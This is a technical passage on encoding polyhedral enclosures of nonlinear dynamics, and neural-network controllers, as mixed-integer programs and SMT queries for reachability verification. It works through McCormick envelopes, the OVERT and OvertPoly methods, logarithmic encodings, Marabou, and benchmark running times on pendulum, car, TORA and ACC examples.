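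No other linear inequalities can improve on these four for a single product on a box because, as Beach and colleagues explain, the envelope is the smallest convex set that contains the product's graph. The difference of squares with one segment per bound has at least twice the gap, since (a + b)² is never less than 4ab. Its disadvantage is greatest when one range is much wider than the other. If y is known exactly, the McCormick envelope is exact, but the difference of squares still has a gap of a²/16.

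### Speed times cosine of heading

At the start, the car's speed v is between 1.5 and 1.51 and its heading θ is between 2.1 and 2.11. Then cos(θ) is between −0.5135 and −0.5048, so the speed and cosine intervals have widths a = 0.01 and b ≈ 0.0086. The product v cos(θ) is between −0.7753 and −0.7573. The table compares four ways of bounding this product, with one segment per bound and tangents at the midpoint.

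| Method | Curved functions besides the cosine | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| Constant bounds from interval arithmetic | 0 | 0.018 |
| Logarithms and exponential, with ξ = 0.1 | 3 | 0.000072 |
| Difference of squares | 2 | 0.000043 |
| McCormick envelope | 0 | 0.000022 |

The cosine's own enclosure adds about 0.00001 to the last three gaps.

The constant bounds are so loose because they ignore where in the box the car is. Their gap shrinks in proportion to the widths, while the gaps of the other three shrink with the square of the widths. On ranges this narrow, the gap of the constant bounds is more than 800 times that of the McCormick envelope.

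Adding segments changes the ranking. With two segments per square, the gap for the difference of squares falls to 0.000011, half the McCormick gap. A single McCormick envelope has no segments, so tightening it requires splitting the box.

### Splitting wide ranges

Splitting becomes necessary when the ranges are wide. If the speed ranges from 0 to 2 and the heading is unrestricted, both widths are 2 and the McCormick gap is 1, half the largest possible product. Dividing the speed range into 32 equal parts, each with its own envelope, reduces the gap to 1/32.

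Beach, Burlacu and colleagues (2023), in the second part of *Enhancements of Discretization Approaches*, describe a way to bound the product xy with few binary variables. They scale x to run from 0 to 1 and write it as L binary digits plus a remainder of at most 2^(−L). The McCormick envelope is exact when one factor can only be 0 or 1, so the product of each digit with y has no error. Only the product of the remainder with y needs a relaxation, and if y also runs from 0 to 1, the relaxation's gap is 2^(−L−2). Splitting y in the same way reduces the gap to 2^(−2L−2).

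For a single product, the digits can all go to one variable or be split between the two. Ten digits for the speed give a gap of 1/1024, and so do five for the speed and five for the cosine. But the car's second coordinate depends on v sin(θ), so the speed appears in two products. Ten digits for the speed are enough for both products, whereas five each for the speed, the cosine and the sine add up to fifteen. If every variable multiplies every other, giving digits to all of them takes half as many.

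### Where the McCormick envelope is not the tightest bound

The envelope is optimal for one product on a full box, but the variables often cannot reach every corner. After a few steps, for instance, the car may be fast only at some headings. *On convex envelopes of bilinear terms over polygonal domains* (2026) strengthens the envelope in such cases by replacing the box with a smaller polygon whose sides are parallel to the axes.

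A sum of products can also have tighter bounds than its terms have separately, as *Bounding the gap between the McCormick relaxation and the convex hull* (2015) shows. Take xy + yz + zx with all three variables between 0 and 1. At the centre, where each variable is ½, the true value is 0.75. The McCormick lower bound on each product is 0 there, so their sum is 0. But the inequality

xy + yz + zx ≥ x + y + z − 1

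also holds, because the difference between its two sides is (1 − x)(1 − y)(1 − z) + xyz, which is never negative. It raises the lower bound at the centre to 0.5. A program that handles each product in isolation does not find this inequality.

### Upper and lower values on a grid

The difference of squares represents a product as one convex function minus another. According to *When MILP Beats QP* (2026), using such a difference is one of two established ways to approximate a function of two variables with linear pieces. The other, on which OvertPoly is based, is to divide the plane into triangles.

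OvertPoly places a grid over the domain and stores a lower and an upper value at each grid point. It divides each rectangular cell into triangles and interpolates linearly between their corners. The lower values produce one surface of triangles and the upper values another, and the region between the surfaces is the polyhedral enclosure. With three variables the triangles become tetrahedra, and with n variables each piece has n + 1 corners.

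*Nonconvex piecewise linear functions* (2017) points out that the interpolated surface depends on the choice of triangles as well as the values at the grid points. For example, the product xy has corner values 0, 0, 0 and 1 on the unit square, and its true value at the centre is 0.25. Splitting the square along the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1) gives an interpolated value of 0.5 there, while splitting it along the other diagonal gives 0. The two surfaces are the McCormick upper and lower bounds, respectively.

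OvertPoly uses Delaunay triangulations, in which no grid point lies inside the circle through a triangle's corners. All four corners of a rectangle lie on one circle, so this rule allows the rectangle to be split along either diagonal. Akinwande and colleagues therefore define a set of grid values as enclosing a function only if the enclosure holds for every permitted triangulation.

OvertPoly builds the grid from OVERT's one-variable bounds. For v cos(θ), the grid's θ coordinates are the breakpoints of the cosine's bounds, and its v coordinates are the end points of the speed range. OvertPoly extends each one-variable bound to the plane by ignoring the other variable, and fills in missing grid points by interpolation. Akinwande and colleagues prove that the enclosures remain valid after both operations. The bounds on v and cos(θ) then have values at the same grid points, so OvertPoly can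 combine them.

### Why sums compose and products do not

Every point in a triangle is a weighted average of the corners, and linear interpolation applies the same weights to the corner values. Adding the upper values of f and g at each corner and interpolating therefore gives the sum of the two interpolated upper bounds, which is at least f + g. Adding the lower values gives a lower bound in the same way. For f − g, the upper value at each corner is the upper value of f minus the lower value of g.

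Multiplication does not have this property. Let f and g both be the function x on the interval from 0 to 1, with grid points at the two ends. The lower and upper values are both exact, 0 at the left end and 1 at the right. Their products are also 0 and 1, and interpolating between these gives the line x. This line is a valid upper bound on x² but not a valid lower bound, because at x = 0.5 the line is at 0.5 while x² is 0.25.

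The upper bound can fail too. If g is 1 − x instead, the products at both ends are 0, so the upper bound is 0 everywhere, although x(1 − x) is 0.25 at the midpoint. In general, if the weights are treated as probabilities, the interpolated product equals the product of the interpolated values plus the covariance of the corner values of f and g. The lower bound can therefore fail when f and g rise together, which makes the covariance positive, and the upper bound can fail when one rises while the other falls.

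### The interval repair and its cost

OvertPoly restores validity by giving up the slopes inside each cell:

1. In each grid cell, take the smallest lower value and the largest upper value of f at the corners, and do the same for g.
2. Multiply these two intervals. The smallest and largest of the four end-point products bound fg throughout the cell.
3. At each grid point, take the smallest lower bound and the largest upper bound from all the cells that meet there.

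The upper value at every corner of a cell is now at least as large as the cell's constant upper bound, so every interpolation between these values is too. By the same argument, interpolations between the lower values never exceed the cell's constant lower bound. Division works in the same way if the enclosure of the divisor excludes zero.

The drawback is that the gap shrinks more slowly as cells are added. For x², treated as the product of x and x on the interval from 0 to 1, n equal cells leave a largest gap of (2n − 1)/n², which is 1 with one cell, 0.75 with two and 0.19 with ten. A chain of ten secants leaves a gap of 0.0025. Doubling the number of cells roughly halves the gap of the repaired product, whereas doubling the number of secants divides the secant gap by four.

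Akinwande and colleagues therefore replace the interval step with McCormick inequalities when the formula contains a product of two terms. They measured the effect on the car over five steps:

| Treatment of the product | Time | Volume of the final reachable set |
|---|---|---|
| McCormick inequalities | 23.81 s | 9.76 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Interval arithmetic | 19.75 s | 2.22 × 10⁻⁶ |

The McCormick version took 21% longer and produced a set 56% smaller in volume. The set is a four-dimensional box, so this reduction would make each side about 19% shorter if spread evenly. For comparison, the initial box has a volume of 2.5 × 10⁻⁷.

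This improvement is much smaller than the 800-fold difference in gaps. For one step from a box, constant bounds would lose no precision here, because the smallest next position combines the smallest current position with the smallest product, which interval arithmetic finds correctly. The relation between the product, the speed and the heading starts to matter when a single query covers several steps. Akinwande and colleagues expect the benefit to grow with the number of steps, but they report only this case.

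### Growth with the number of variables

A grid with ten points per variable has 100 points for two variables and a million for six. Each cell also divides into more pieces as the dimension rises, from two triangles for a square to at least five tetrahedra for a cube. The dimension of each grid is the number of variables in a single update function, not in the whole state. The adaptive cruise control example of Akinwande and colleagues has six state variables, but each update function depends on at most three of them. A system that couples all six in one formula would be much harder for this method.

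Rewriting gives every nonlinear operation its own one-variable enclosure, so the sizes of the enclosures add instead of multiplying. Siefert and colleagues compared the two approaches for xy with x and y between −1 and 1, choosing spacings for similar accuracy. With 3 sample points per axis, the grid needed 5 binary variables and the difference of squares needed 10. With 12 points per axis, the grid needed 122 and the difference of squares needed 34.

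Siefert and colleagues also give a general bound, based on Kolmogorov's theorem that every continuous function on a cube can be written using only sums and continuous one-variable functions. For one output, six variables and ten breakpoints per one-variable function, the bound is 702 binary variables. It is mainly of theoretical interest, because the theorem's one-variable functions cannot always be smooth and might need far more than ten breakpoints. In practice, the order of operations in a function's formula provides a decomposition, although they note that it may not be the most concise one.

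Rewriting moves part of the exponential growth into the solver's search rather than removing it. Six enclosures with ten segments each still allow a million segment combinations.

Rewriting also loses information about how the parts of a formula depend on each other. The bound on an outer function uses only the inner function's interval, as *Extracting structure from functional expressions for continuous and discrete relaxations of MINLP* (2022) observes of the classical method in global optimisation. This is why the interval for x² − x was twice as long as its true range. The linking constraints recover some of the lost information, but each auxiliary variable can still move independently within its own gap.

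Newer relaxations keep more of the structure. *Extracting structure* uses the shape of the inner function to bound the outer one. *Axis-Aligned Relaxations for Mixed-Integer Nonlinear Programming* (2026) does this without adding variables for estimates of the inner function, and proves that its relaxation is tighter than that of an earlier method that needs them.

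## Encoding the enclosure and the controller as a mixed-integer program

Once bounds replace every nonlinear term, the closed loop consists of linear equations, ReLUs and chains of line segments. There are several ways to encode a chain with 0/1 variables. They all give the same answer, but the solver can take much longer with some than with others.

### A one-step program for the pendulum

The pendulum's real controller has 50 hidden units, so a controller with a single unit makes a more readable example. Suppose it pushes back only when the angle and velocity add up to more than 1.2:

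u = −max(0, angle + velocity − 1.2)

Let z be the input of this ReLU, r its output, and d a 0/1 variable that is 1 when the unit is active. On the initial box, z lies between −0.2 and 0.2. The following program finds the smallest next velocity:

| Part | Contents |
|---|---|
| Objective | minimise velocity + 0.2s + 0.8u |
| Initial box | 1 ≤ angle ≤ 1.2 and 0 ≤ velocity ≤ 0.2 |
| Input of the unit | z = angle + velocity − 1.2 |
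| ReLU | r ≥ 0, r ≥ z, r ≤ 0.2d, r ≤ z + 0.2(1 − d), d is 0 or 1 |
| Torque | u = −r |
| Enclosure of the sine | 0.8414 + 0.4528 (angle − 1) ≤ s ≤ 0.8913 + 0.4536 (angle − 1.1) |

If d is 1, the ReLU constraints force r = z and z ≥ 0. If d is 0, they force r = 0 and z ≤ 0. For a unit whose input lies between a negative number a and a positive number b, the general form is

r ≥ 0, r ≥ z, r ≤ bd, r ≤ z − a(1 − d)

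These are called big-M constraints because a and b must be large enough to switch off whichever constraint does not apply. A larger network repeats the same lines for each unit, with linear equations between the layers. OVERT and OvertPoly take this encoding from MIPVerify, an earlier network verifier.

With d free to take any value between 0 and 1, the first linear program has a minimum of 0.106, at d = 0.5. Setting d to 0 raises the minimum to 0.168 and setting it to 1 raises it to 0.186, so the smallest next velocity is 0.168. Maximising the next velocity gives 0.369. The next angle depends only on the current angle and velocity, and ranges from 1 to 1.22. These velocity and angle ranges define the box that encloses the next reachable set.

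A system with n state variables needs 2n such programs per step. Sidrane and colleagues set each side of the box to the bound that the solver has proved, because the best solution it has found could make the box too small. *OVERTVerify.jl*, the code SISL released with the OVERT paper, uses the open-source solver GLPK by default. SISL recommends the commercial solver Gurobi, which the paper's experiments used. A query over several steps contains several copies of the constraints.

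Smooth activation functions have no exact encoding of this kind. But tanh is convex for negative inputs and concave for positive ones, so Sidrane and colleagues can enclose each tanh unit the same way they enclose the sine. They tested this on a pendulum controller with 25 tanh units and still got tight reachable sets, although they don't expect the method to scale as well as it does for ReLU networks.

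### Why tight limits matter

When d can be fractional, r can be as large as b(z − a)/(b − a), and the allowed pairs (z, r) fill a triangle with corners (a, 0), (0, 0) and (b, b). In the example, r can reach 0.1 at z = 0, where the true output is 0.

Suppose we had used the limits −2 and 2 instead of −0.2 and 0.2. They are still correct, and the final answer is still 0.168. But r can now reach 1 at z = 0, and the minimum of the first linear program drops from 0.106 to −0.614. To prove that the next velocity stays above 0.1, the solver now has to branch, whereas with the tight limits the first linear program was enough. Branching on one unit takes little computation, but a network with dozens of loosely bounded units can produce a very large search.

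Tight limits also remove 0/1 variables. If b is zero or negative, the unit is always inactive and r = 0. If a is zero or positive, the unit is always active and r = z. Only units whose limits have opposite signs need a 0/1 variable. The limits have to be valid, because if b is smaller than an input the unit can receive, the program excludes real trajectories and a proof about it no longer covers the pendulum.

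When the inputs range over a box, interval arithmetic gives exact limits for the first layer. In later layers its limits can be too loose, because it ignores how the units depend on each other. For example, two first-layer units with inputs angle − 1.1 and 1.1 − angle each have outputs between 0 and 0.1 on the initial box. A second-layer unit adds the two outputs and subtracts 0.15, so interval arithmetic places its input between −0.15 and 0.05 and leaves the unit undecided. But only one of the two outputs can be positive at a time, so their sum never exceeds 0.1 and the unit is always inactive.

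The triangles are enough to show this, because they bound the two outputs by (angle − 1)/2 and (1.2 − angle)/2, which add up to 0.1. CROWN, a method for bounding networks, applies the same principle by bounding units with linear functions and substituting these back through the earlier layers.

Akinwande and colleagues compared CROWN with MaxSens, the method OVERT uses for these limits. Their TORA benchmark, the cart with a rotating weight, has a controller with three hidden layers of 100 units. CROWN reduced the number of undecided units from 126 to 53, and they reported a 13% reduction in running time. On the unicycle benchmark, a version of the car example, the number of undecided units stayed at 5. That controller has only one hidden layer, so CROWN had no dependencies between layers to use.

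The number of units in a controller is a poor guide to how hard the controller is to verify. When Akinwande and colleagues trained a new TORA controller with the same architecture, the verification time fell from 562 seconds to 2. They suggest that the new networks are better conditioned.

### One side of the enclosure is free

Between 0 and π/2, OVERT's upper bound on the sine consists of the tangents y = x and y = 1. The bound at each angle is the smaller of the two values. To stay below the smaller value, s only has to stay below both:

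s ≤ angle and s ≤ 1

These are linear constraints without 0/1 variables, and adding tangents only adds more such constraints. The same is true of the lower bound on a convex region.

The secants are different. The two-segment lower bound on this range consists of the lines

0.876 angle and 0.771 + 0.332 (angle − 0.881)

The bound is again the smaller of the two values, but s now has to be above it, so s only has to exceed one of the lines. Imposing both constraints would be wrong because, at an angle of 0.5, the second line has a height of 0.645 while the sine is 0.479. The solver therefore has to choose a line, which requires a 0/1 variable.

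An enclosure with one secant on one side and any number of tangents on the other needs only linear constraints, because there is no choice between secants to encode. This is why the sine adds no 0/1 variables to the one-step program above. In *Building Formulations for Piecewise Linear Relaxations of Nonlinear Functions*, Lyu, Hicks and Huchette (2023) state the general condition that an enclosure needs only linear constraints if its lower bound is convex and its upper bound is concave.

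If the domain contains an inflection point, one 0/1 variable can select the region. For the sine from −π/2 to π/2, the variable records the sign of the angle, and each half then has one secant and as many tangents as we like. The secants leave a gap of up to 0.21, so a close fit needs more of them. *Piecewise linear approximation for MILP leveraging piecewise convexity to improve performance* (2023) uses a similar idea for functions of several variables. Its algorithm splits the domain into two regions and fits a set of planes to each, which also takes one 0/1 variable.

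The ReLU also needs its binary variable d in only one direction. When a smaller r improves the objective, only the constraints r ≥ 0 and r ≥ z matter, and neither contains d. Maximising the next velocity in the example therefore takes no branching.

### Hat functions

OVERT does not treat the two sides differently. It writes each bound as a sum of hat functions, one per breakpoint. The hat for breakpoint xᵢ is 1 at xᵢ, falls in a straight line to 0 at the neighbouring breakpoints, and is 0 everywhere else:

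hᵢ(x) = max(0, min((x − xᵢ₋₁)/(xᵢ − xᵢ₋₁), (xᵢ₊₁ − x)/(xᵢ₊₁ − xᵢ)))

The first and last breakpoints have only half a hat, so they do not need the minimum. Multiplying each hat by the height yᵢ of the bound at its breakpoint and adding the results gives the whole chain. For the two-segment lower bound of the sine, this is

0.771 max(0, min(x/0.881, (1.571 − x)/0.690)) + max(0, (x − 0.881)/0.690)

The hat at 0 has height 0, so it drops out. At x = 0.5, the first term is 0.438 and the second is 0, so the bound is 0.438.

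Every operation in this formula is a ReLU or can be rewritten using one, since min(a, b) = a − max(0, a − b). The bound is therefore a small ReLU network, and the solver can handle the plant and the controller the same way. The big-M limits come from the intervals OVERT has already computed for its variables.

The disadvantage is the number of 0/1 variables. A chain with n segments has n − 1 full hats with two operations each and two half hats with one operation each, so it needs up to 2n variables per bound and 4n per enclosure.

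The linear relaxation is also loose, because the formula treats the hats as unrelated. At x = 0.881, the lower bound is 0.771, but if the 0/1 variables can be fractional, both hats can be 0 and s can be as low as 0. At any x, the hats add up to 1 and the sum of hᵢxᵢ is x. Adding these two equations as constraints would raise the minimum of s from 0 to 0.561.

### Weights on neighbouring breakpoints

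The convex-combination form includes both equations from the start. It replaces the hats with a weight λᵢ for each breakpoint. The weights are non-negative and satisfy

λ₀ + λ₁ + … + λₙ = 1

x = λ₀x₀ + λ₁x₁ + … + λₙxₙ

y = λ₀y₀ + λ₁y₁ + … + λₙyₙ

where y is the height of the bound at x. These equations alone would allow averages of distant breakpoints, which do not lie on the chain. Only two neighbouring breakpoints may carry weight, a condition that the optimisation literature calls SOS2.

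The simplest way to enforce it is to give each segment a 0/1 variable dᵢ, require exactly one of these variables to be 1, and allow a breakpoint to carry weight only if it belongs to the chosen segment. For an interior breakpoint, this means λᵢ ≤ dᵢ + dᵢ₊₁. A chain of n segments needs n of these variables.

OvertPoly uses the same form for its grids, with one 0/1 variable per triangle or tetrahedron. Akinwande and colleagues took it from *Using Piecewise Linear Functions for Solving MINLPs*, a 2011 chapter by Geissler and colleagues on solving nonlinear problems with purely linear mixed-integer methods. The lower and upper bounds share one set of weights:

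λ₀L₀ + … + λₙLₙ ≤ s ≤ λ₀U₀ + … + λₙUₙ

Here Lᵢ and Uᵢ are the values of the lower and upper bounds at breakpoint i. Both bounds need values at the same points, so OvertPoly merges their breakpoints.

### Numbering the segments in binary

The logarithmic form gives each segment a binary code, so n segments need only log₂(n) binary variables, rounded up. For example, eight segments need three variables.

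OVERT's upper bound for the sine from −π/2 to π/2 has four segments. The constraints below follow the four-segment example in *Nonconvex piecewise linear functions*, with the weights numbered from 1 to 5:

λ₃ ≤ d₁

λ₁ + λ₅ ≤ 1 − d₁

λ₄ + λ₅ ≤ d₂

λ₁ + λ₂ ≤ 1 − d₂

| Segment | d₁ | d₂ | Weights that can be positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.571 to −0.881 | 0 | 0 | λ₁, λ₂ |
| −0.881 to 0 | 1 | 0 | λ₂, λ₃ |
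| 0 to 1 | 1 | 1 | λ₃, λ₄ |
| 1 to 1.571 | 0 | 1 | λ₄, λ₅ |

This is a Gray code, meaning that the codes of neighbouring segments differ in only one digit. Ordinary binary counting (00, 01, 10, 11) would not work with shared weights because the codes for the second and third segments differ in both digits. No digit could then rule out the breakpoint between them, and the code 00 would allow weight on three breakpoints at once.

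OvertPoly's version avoids this restriction by giving each piece its own weights instead of sharing them. Any numbering then works, although Akinwande and colleagues still use a Gray code. The price is a larger number of continuous variables. A grid with ten points for each of three variables has 729 cells and at least 3645 tetrahedra. The logarithmic form replaces 3645 binary variables with 12, but the number of weights rises from 1000 to 14,580. (The printed formula for the lower bound in this version uses the upper values by mistake.)

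Using fewer variables does not always shorten the search, because fixing one digit can leave the relaxation almost unchanged. At angle 0, the upper bound in the example is 0, but the relaxation allows s to reach 0.222 by averaging the breakpoints at −1.571 and 1. Setting d₁ to 0 keeps the first and last segments, which contain both breakpoints, so s can still reach 0.222. Setting d₂ to either value separates the two breakpoints and lowers the limit to 0. *Nonconvex piecewise linear functions* describes new encodings of the same size that branch better, and reports speed-ups of 1.5 to 3 times on harder problems with functions of one variable.

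### Encoding both bounds together

Lyu and colleagues show that encoding the two bounds together can reduce the number of binary variables. In one of their examples, separate logarithmic encodings of the bounds need 8 binary variables, and merging the breakpoints reduces this to 4. The region between the bounds in this example consists of eight triangles, and encoding the choice of triangle directly takes only 3. In their experiments, sharing one set of binary variables between several functions of the same input made the solver up to six times as fast.

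The same options apply to the sine from −π/2 to π/2, with four segments in each bound. Merging the breakpoints divides the domain into six segments. Alternatively, the enclosure can be split into four convex pieces, each with one secant on one side and tangents on the other.

| Encoding of the enclosure | 0/1 variables |
|---|---|
| Hat functions | 16 |
| One variable per segment, bounds separate | 8 |
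| One variable per segment, breakpoints merged | 6 |
| Logarithmic, bounds separate | 4 |
| Logarithmic, breakpoints merged | 3 |
| Logarithmic, one code per convex piece | 2 |

The last encoding also makes use of the free side, since additional tangents do not add any pieces.

### What makes a relaxation tight

An encoding should exclude as many false points as possible before any branching. In the MILP literature, an encoding is sharp if its relaxation allows only points (x, y) that are weighted averages of points on the chain. No linear relaxation can exclude more points, because linear constraints that allow two points also allow everything on the line segment between them. A sharp encoding is ideal if every corner of its relaxation also has whole-number values for the 0/1 variables.

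Vielma, Ahmed and Nemhauser (2009), in *Mixed-Integer Models for Nonseparable Piecewise-Linear Optimization*, compare the standard encodings in these terms and prove that every ideal encoding is sharp. This holds because each corner of an ideal relaxation lies on the chain, and every other point of the relaxation is a weighted average of corners.

The sum of hats is not sharp, as the value of 0 instead of 0.561 shows. The form with one variable per segment is sharp, but it is not ideal with three or more segments. For example, one corner of its relaxation puts weight ½ on each of the first two breakpoints and sets d₁ = d₃ = ½. These weights already describe a point on the first segment, but the solver may still have to branch because d₁ and d₃ are fractional. The logarithmic forms are ideal.

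These properties apply to each chain on its own. A program that combines many ideal encodings can still have a loose relaxation, and this happens even within a single ReLU unit. The unit's big-M constraints are ideal with respect to its total input z, but not with respect to the separate inputs that make up z.

For a unit with z = x + y, where x and y both lie between −1 and 1, the true output at x = 1 and y = −1 is 0, but the triangle allows r to be as large as 1. This point is a corner of the input box and not an average of any other inputs, so a sharp relaxation would allow only r = 0 there. The inequalities r ≤ x + 1 and r ≤ y + 1 hold for all inputs and remove the error at this corner.

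Anderson and colleagues (2020) worked out the complete family of such inequalities. Each subset of the unit's inputs gives one inequality, so a unit with 100 inputs has about 10³⁰. They therefore suggest adding inequalities only as the solver needs them. Akinwande and colleagues instead added the first 100 in lexicographic order, which does not favor the useful ones.

### Leaving out unrelated variables

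Much of the one-step program is irrelevant to some state variables. The pendulum's next angle depends on neither the sine nor the controller, so the programs that bound it can leave both out. OvertPoly automates this with a dependency graph, which links two parts of the model if one uses the other's output. The program for each state variable contains only the parts that variable depends on.

On the adaptive cruise control benchmark (ACC), where each update function uses at most three of the six state variables, leaving out the others reduced the running time from 186.13 to 12.19 seconds. On the pendulum, the running time fell from 2.63 to 1.07 seconds. The irrelevant constraints don't change the optimum, but the solver still has to find consistent values for their 0/1 variables. The savings shrink when one program covers several steps, because each variable then also depends on whatever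 affected it earlier. For example, the pendulum's angle after two steps depends on the torque in the first.

### Measured running times

The table shows the running times that Akinwande and colleagues report for these changes. The percentages are recalculated from the seconds.

| Change | Benchmark | Before | After | Change in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving out unrelated variables | Pendulum | 2.63 s | 1.07 s | −59% |
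| Leaving out unrelated variables | ACC | 186.13 s | 12.19 s | −93% |
| Logarithmic form | TORA | 519.6 s | 354.37 s | −32% |
| Logarithmic form | Unicycle | 1948.6 s | 1634.31 s | −16% |
| 100 extra ReLU inequalities | TORA | 519.6 s | 304.81 s | −41% |
| 100 extra ReLU inequalities | Unicycle | 1948.6 s | 2285.45 s | +17% |

The paper describes the two TORA improvements as 46% and 70%. These figures are increases in speed: 519.6 divided by 354.37 is about 1.47, and 519.6 divided by 304.81 is about 1.70. In terms of time saved, they correspond to 32% and 41%. (The paper also labels the unicycle's 1948.6 seconds as a run without CROWN in one place and with it in another. This should matter little, since CROWN did not remove any undecided units there.)

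The extra inequalities helped on TORA, whose controller has many undecided units. They could help little on the unicycle, whose controller has only five, and the solver still had to process them.

Akinwande and colleagues conclude from the moderate effect of the logarithmic form that the number of binary variables is not the main factor in solving time. This is plausible, but the experiment does not isolate the effect of that number, because their logarithmic form also gives each piece its own weights, which tightens the relaxation and adds continuous variables.

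Two benchmarks are also too few to rank the encodings in general. *Benchmarking Piecewise Linear Reformulations for MINLPs* (2023) similarly criticizes earlier comparisons, most of which tested only some of the encodings on very specific problems. Its study covers more than 750 problems from a public library, all rewritten so that every nonlinear function in them has one variable, as in OVERT.

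## Encoding the enclosure for an SMT solver

An SMT solver can use the same enclosure as a MILP solver. It only determines whether any trajectory violates the property, while a MILP solver can compute how far the pendulum swings. Solvers descended from Reluplex accept linear constraints and ReLUs, so the bounds have to be expressed with those.

### One ReLU per change of slope

The maximum of two numbers needs only one ReLU:

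max(x, y) = x + ReLU(y − x)

If y is the larger number, ReLU(y − x) equals y − x and the sum is y. Otherwise the ReLU is zero and the sum is x. OVERT's hat functions turn into ReLUs in a similar way, as the previous section showed. A shorter form starts with the line through the first segment and adds one ReLU at each interior breakpoint:

g(x) = y₀ + m₁(x − x₀) + (m₂ − m₁) ReLU(x − x₁) + … + (mₙ − mₙ₋₁) ReLU(x − xₙ₋₁)

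Here mᵢ is the slope of segment i. Every ReLU is zero to the left of x₁. The first ReLU grows at rate 1 to the right of x₁, which changes the slope from m₁ to m₂. A chain of n segments therefore needs n − 1 ReLUs, whereas the hat functions need up to 2n.

For the sine from 0 to π/2, the two-segment lower bound has slopes 0.876 and 0.332, and the upper bound has slopes 1 and 0:

L(x) = 0.876x − 0.544 ReLU(x − 0.881)

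U(x) = x − ReLU(x − 1)

From −π/2 to π/2, each bound has four segments:

L(x) = −1 + ReLU(x + 1) − 0.124 ReLU(x) − 0.544 ReLU(x − 0.881)

U(x) = −1 + 0.332 (x + 1.571) + 0.544 ReLU(x + 0.881) + 0.124 ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1)

At x = 0.5, the bounds are 0.438 and 0.50, and the true value is 0.479. The bounds share ReLU(x), so the enclosure needs five different ReLUs, compared with 16 binary variables for the hat functions. The coefficients are rounded, so a real query needs a small margin, such as OVERT's 0.01.

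(Anyone copying the sine bounds from the OVERT paper should note a sign error in the printed upper bound, where one x − 1.0 should be −(x − 1.0). The printed bound is still valid, but it has no margin at angle 0.)

### Adding the negated property

The solver looks for a violation, so the query contains the negation of the property. The pendulum's angle must stay at or above −0.2167 for 25 steps. Sidrane and colleagues run one query per step and add the constraint angle ≤ −0.2167 at that step. If all 25 answers are UNSAT, the property holds. A solver that accepts disjunctions could also take all the steps in one query:

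angle₁ ≤ −0.2167 or angle₂ ≤ −0.2167 or … or angle₂₅ ≤ −0.2167

A trajectory violates a goal-reaching property if it misses the goal at every step. The car's goal is a box with the first coordinate between −0.6 and 0.6 and the second between −0.2 and 0.2. The car is outside the box if at least one of four inequalities holds, so the negated property is a conjunction of ten four-way disjunctions, one per step. An UNSAT result proves that every start reaches the goal within ten steps, even if different starts arrive at different steps.

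### Splitting only when needed

Reluplex extends the simplex algorithm by treating the input and output of each ReLU as separate variables. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) explains that these variables may temporarily violate the ReLU constraint, and that the algorithm repairs violations as it runs. It may still need to split some ReLUs into cases to guarantee that it terminates.

For example, the one-unit controller from the previous section has a unit with input z = angle + velocity − 1.2 and output r, and it applies a torque of −r. If the next velocity must stay above 0.15 from every state in the initial box, the query constrains the next velocity to be at most 0.15.

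1. The simplex algorithm finds values that satisfy all the linear constraints, for example angle 1.2, velocity 0, s = 0.932, z = 0 and r = 0.1. The next velocity is 0.106.
2. These values violate the ReLU, because an input of 0 should give an output of 0.
3. Lowering r to 0 raises the next velocity to 0.186. Raising z to 0.1 instead, by setting the velocity to 0.1, raises it to 0.206. Both values exceed 0.15, so neither repair works.
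4. The solver splits the ReLU. If the unit is inactive, the next velocity is at least 0.168, and if it is active, at least 0.186. Both cases contradict the query, so the answer is UNSAT.

Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, now uses a different procedure, DeepSoI, by default. As Wu and colleagues describe, DeepSoI adds up the violations of all the piecewise-linear constraints and searches for values that bring the total to zero. The solver splits the constraint with the largest estimated effect on the total. To reduce the computation needed for each split, Marabou prepares each constraint in advance. For y = max(x₁, x₂), it introduces a₁ = y − x₁ and a₂ = y − x₂, both at least zero. It can then choose a case by setting a₁ ≤ 0 or a₂ ≤ 0, without adding an equation. This change cut the running time of the simplex component by more than half.

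Marabou also recomputes bounds on the network with CROWN at every new search state, which can fix more ReLUs as active or inactive without a split. This analysis runs only if Marabou can infer a network structure from the constraints. An enclosure may prevent that, since the angle does not determine s. A possible remedy is to write s = L(angle) + w, where w is an extra input between 0 and the largest distance between L and U, and to keep s ≤ U(angle) as a constraint.

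*PICID* (2025) adds a way for Marabou to learn from failed branches. When Marabou finds that a branch has no solution, the method analyses the proof to find which earlier case choices caused the conflict. The solver then excludes that combination from the rest of the search.

### Constraints that Marabou accepts

Marabou decides only piecewise-linear constraints exactly. The table groups all of Marabou's constraints by how Wu and colleagues say it handles them.

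| Constraint | Treatment in Marabou 2.0 |
|---|---|
| ReLU, leaky ReLU, maximum, absolute value, sign, clipping, rounding | Exact, by case splits |
| Disjunction of linear constraints | Exact, by case splits |
| Sigmoid and tanh | Approximate, with optional refinement during the search |
| Product of two variables, softmax | Approximate, without this refinement |
| Sine, cosine, exponential, logarithm | Not on the list |

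Disjunctions offer a second way to encode the sine's lower bound. From 0 to π/2, s only has to exceed one of the two secants:

s ≥ 0.876x or s ≥ 0.771 + 0.332 (x − 0.881)

One two-way disjunction thus replaces the ReLU. The upper bound needs neither.

To encode a product, such as the car's speed times the cosine of its heading, the user can rewrite it as a difference of squares and enclose each square with linear segments. Marabou can then split the problem into cases by segment, whereas its built-in product constraint cannot be split into exact cases.

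Marabou's Python documentation lists separate functions for adding linear equations, absolute values and disjunctions. The *Marabou Tutorial* slides describe this documentation as outdated, so users should check the functions against the installed version.

### Refining the enclosure during the search

A fixed enclosure has the same accuracy everywhere, although the solver may need a close fit at only a few angles. Cimatti, Griggio and colleagues (2018), in *Satisfiability Modulo Transcendental Functions via Incremental Linearization*, start with almost no enclosure and add line segments only where a candidate solution is wrong.

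One method first replaces the sine with an unspecified function that satisfies a few simple rules. For example, its values lie between −1 and 1, and it stays below x for x between 0 and π. An SMT solver for linear arithmetic then looks for a solution. If it finds none, the original problem has none either, because the sine satisfies all the rules. If it finds a candidate, the method compares the candidate's value for the sine with the true one. Where the sine is concave, the method corrects a value that is too high with a tangent and a value that is too low with two secants. Where the sine is convex, it uses secants for values that are too high and a tangent for values that are too low. The solver then searches again.

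In the spurious counterexample from the first section, the pendulum starts at angle 1.1, and the fixed enclosure allows s = 0.8867, which puts the next velocity below the threshold of 0.018. Incremental linearisation would compare 0.8867 with sin(1.1) ≈ 0.8912 and add secants that meet at angle 1.1. The next velocity would then be at least about 0.0182, so the answer would change to UNSAT. One correction is enough because the query fixes the angle.

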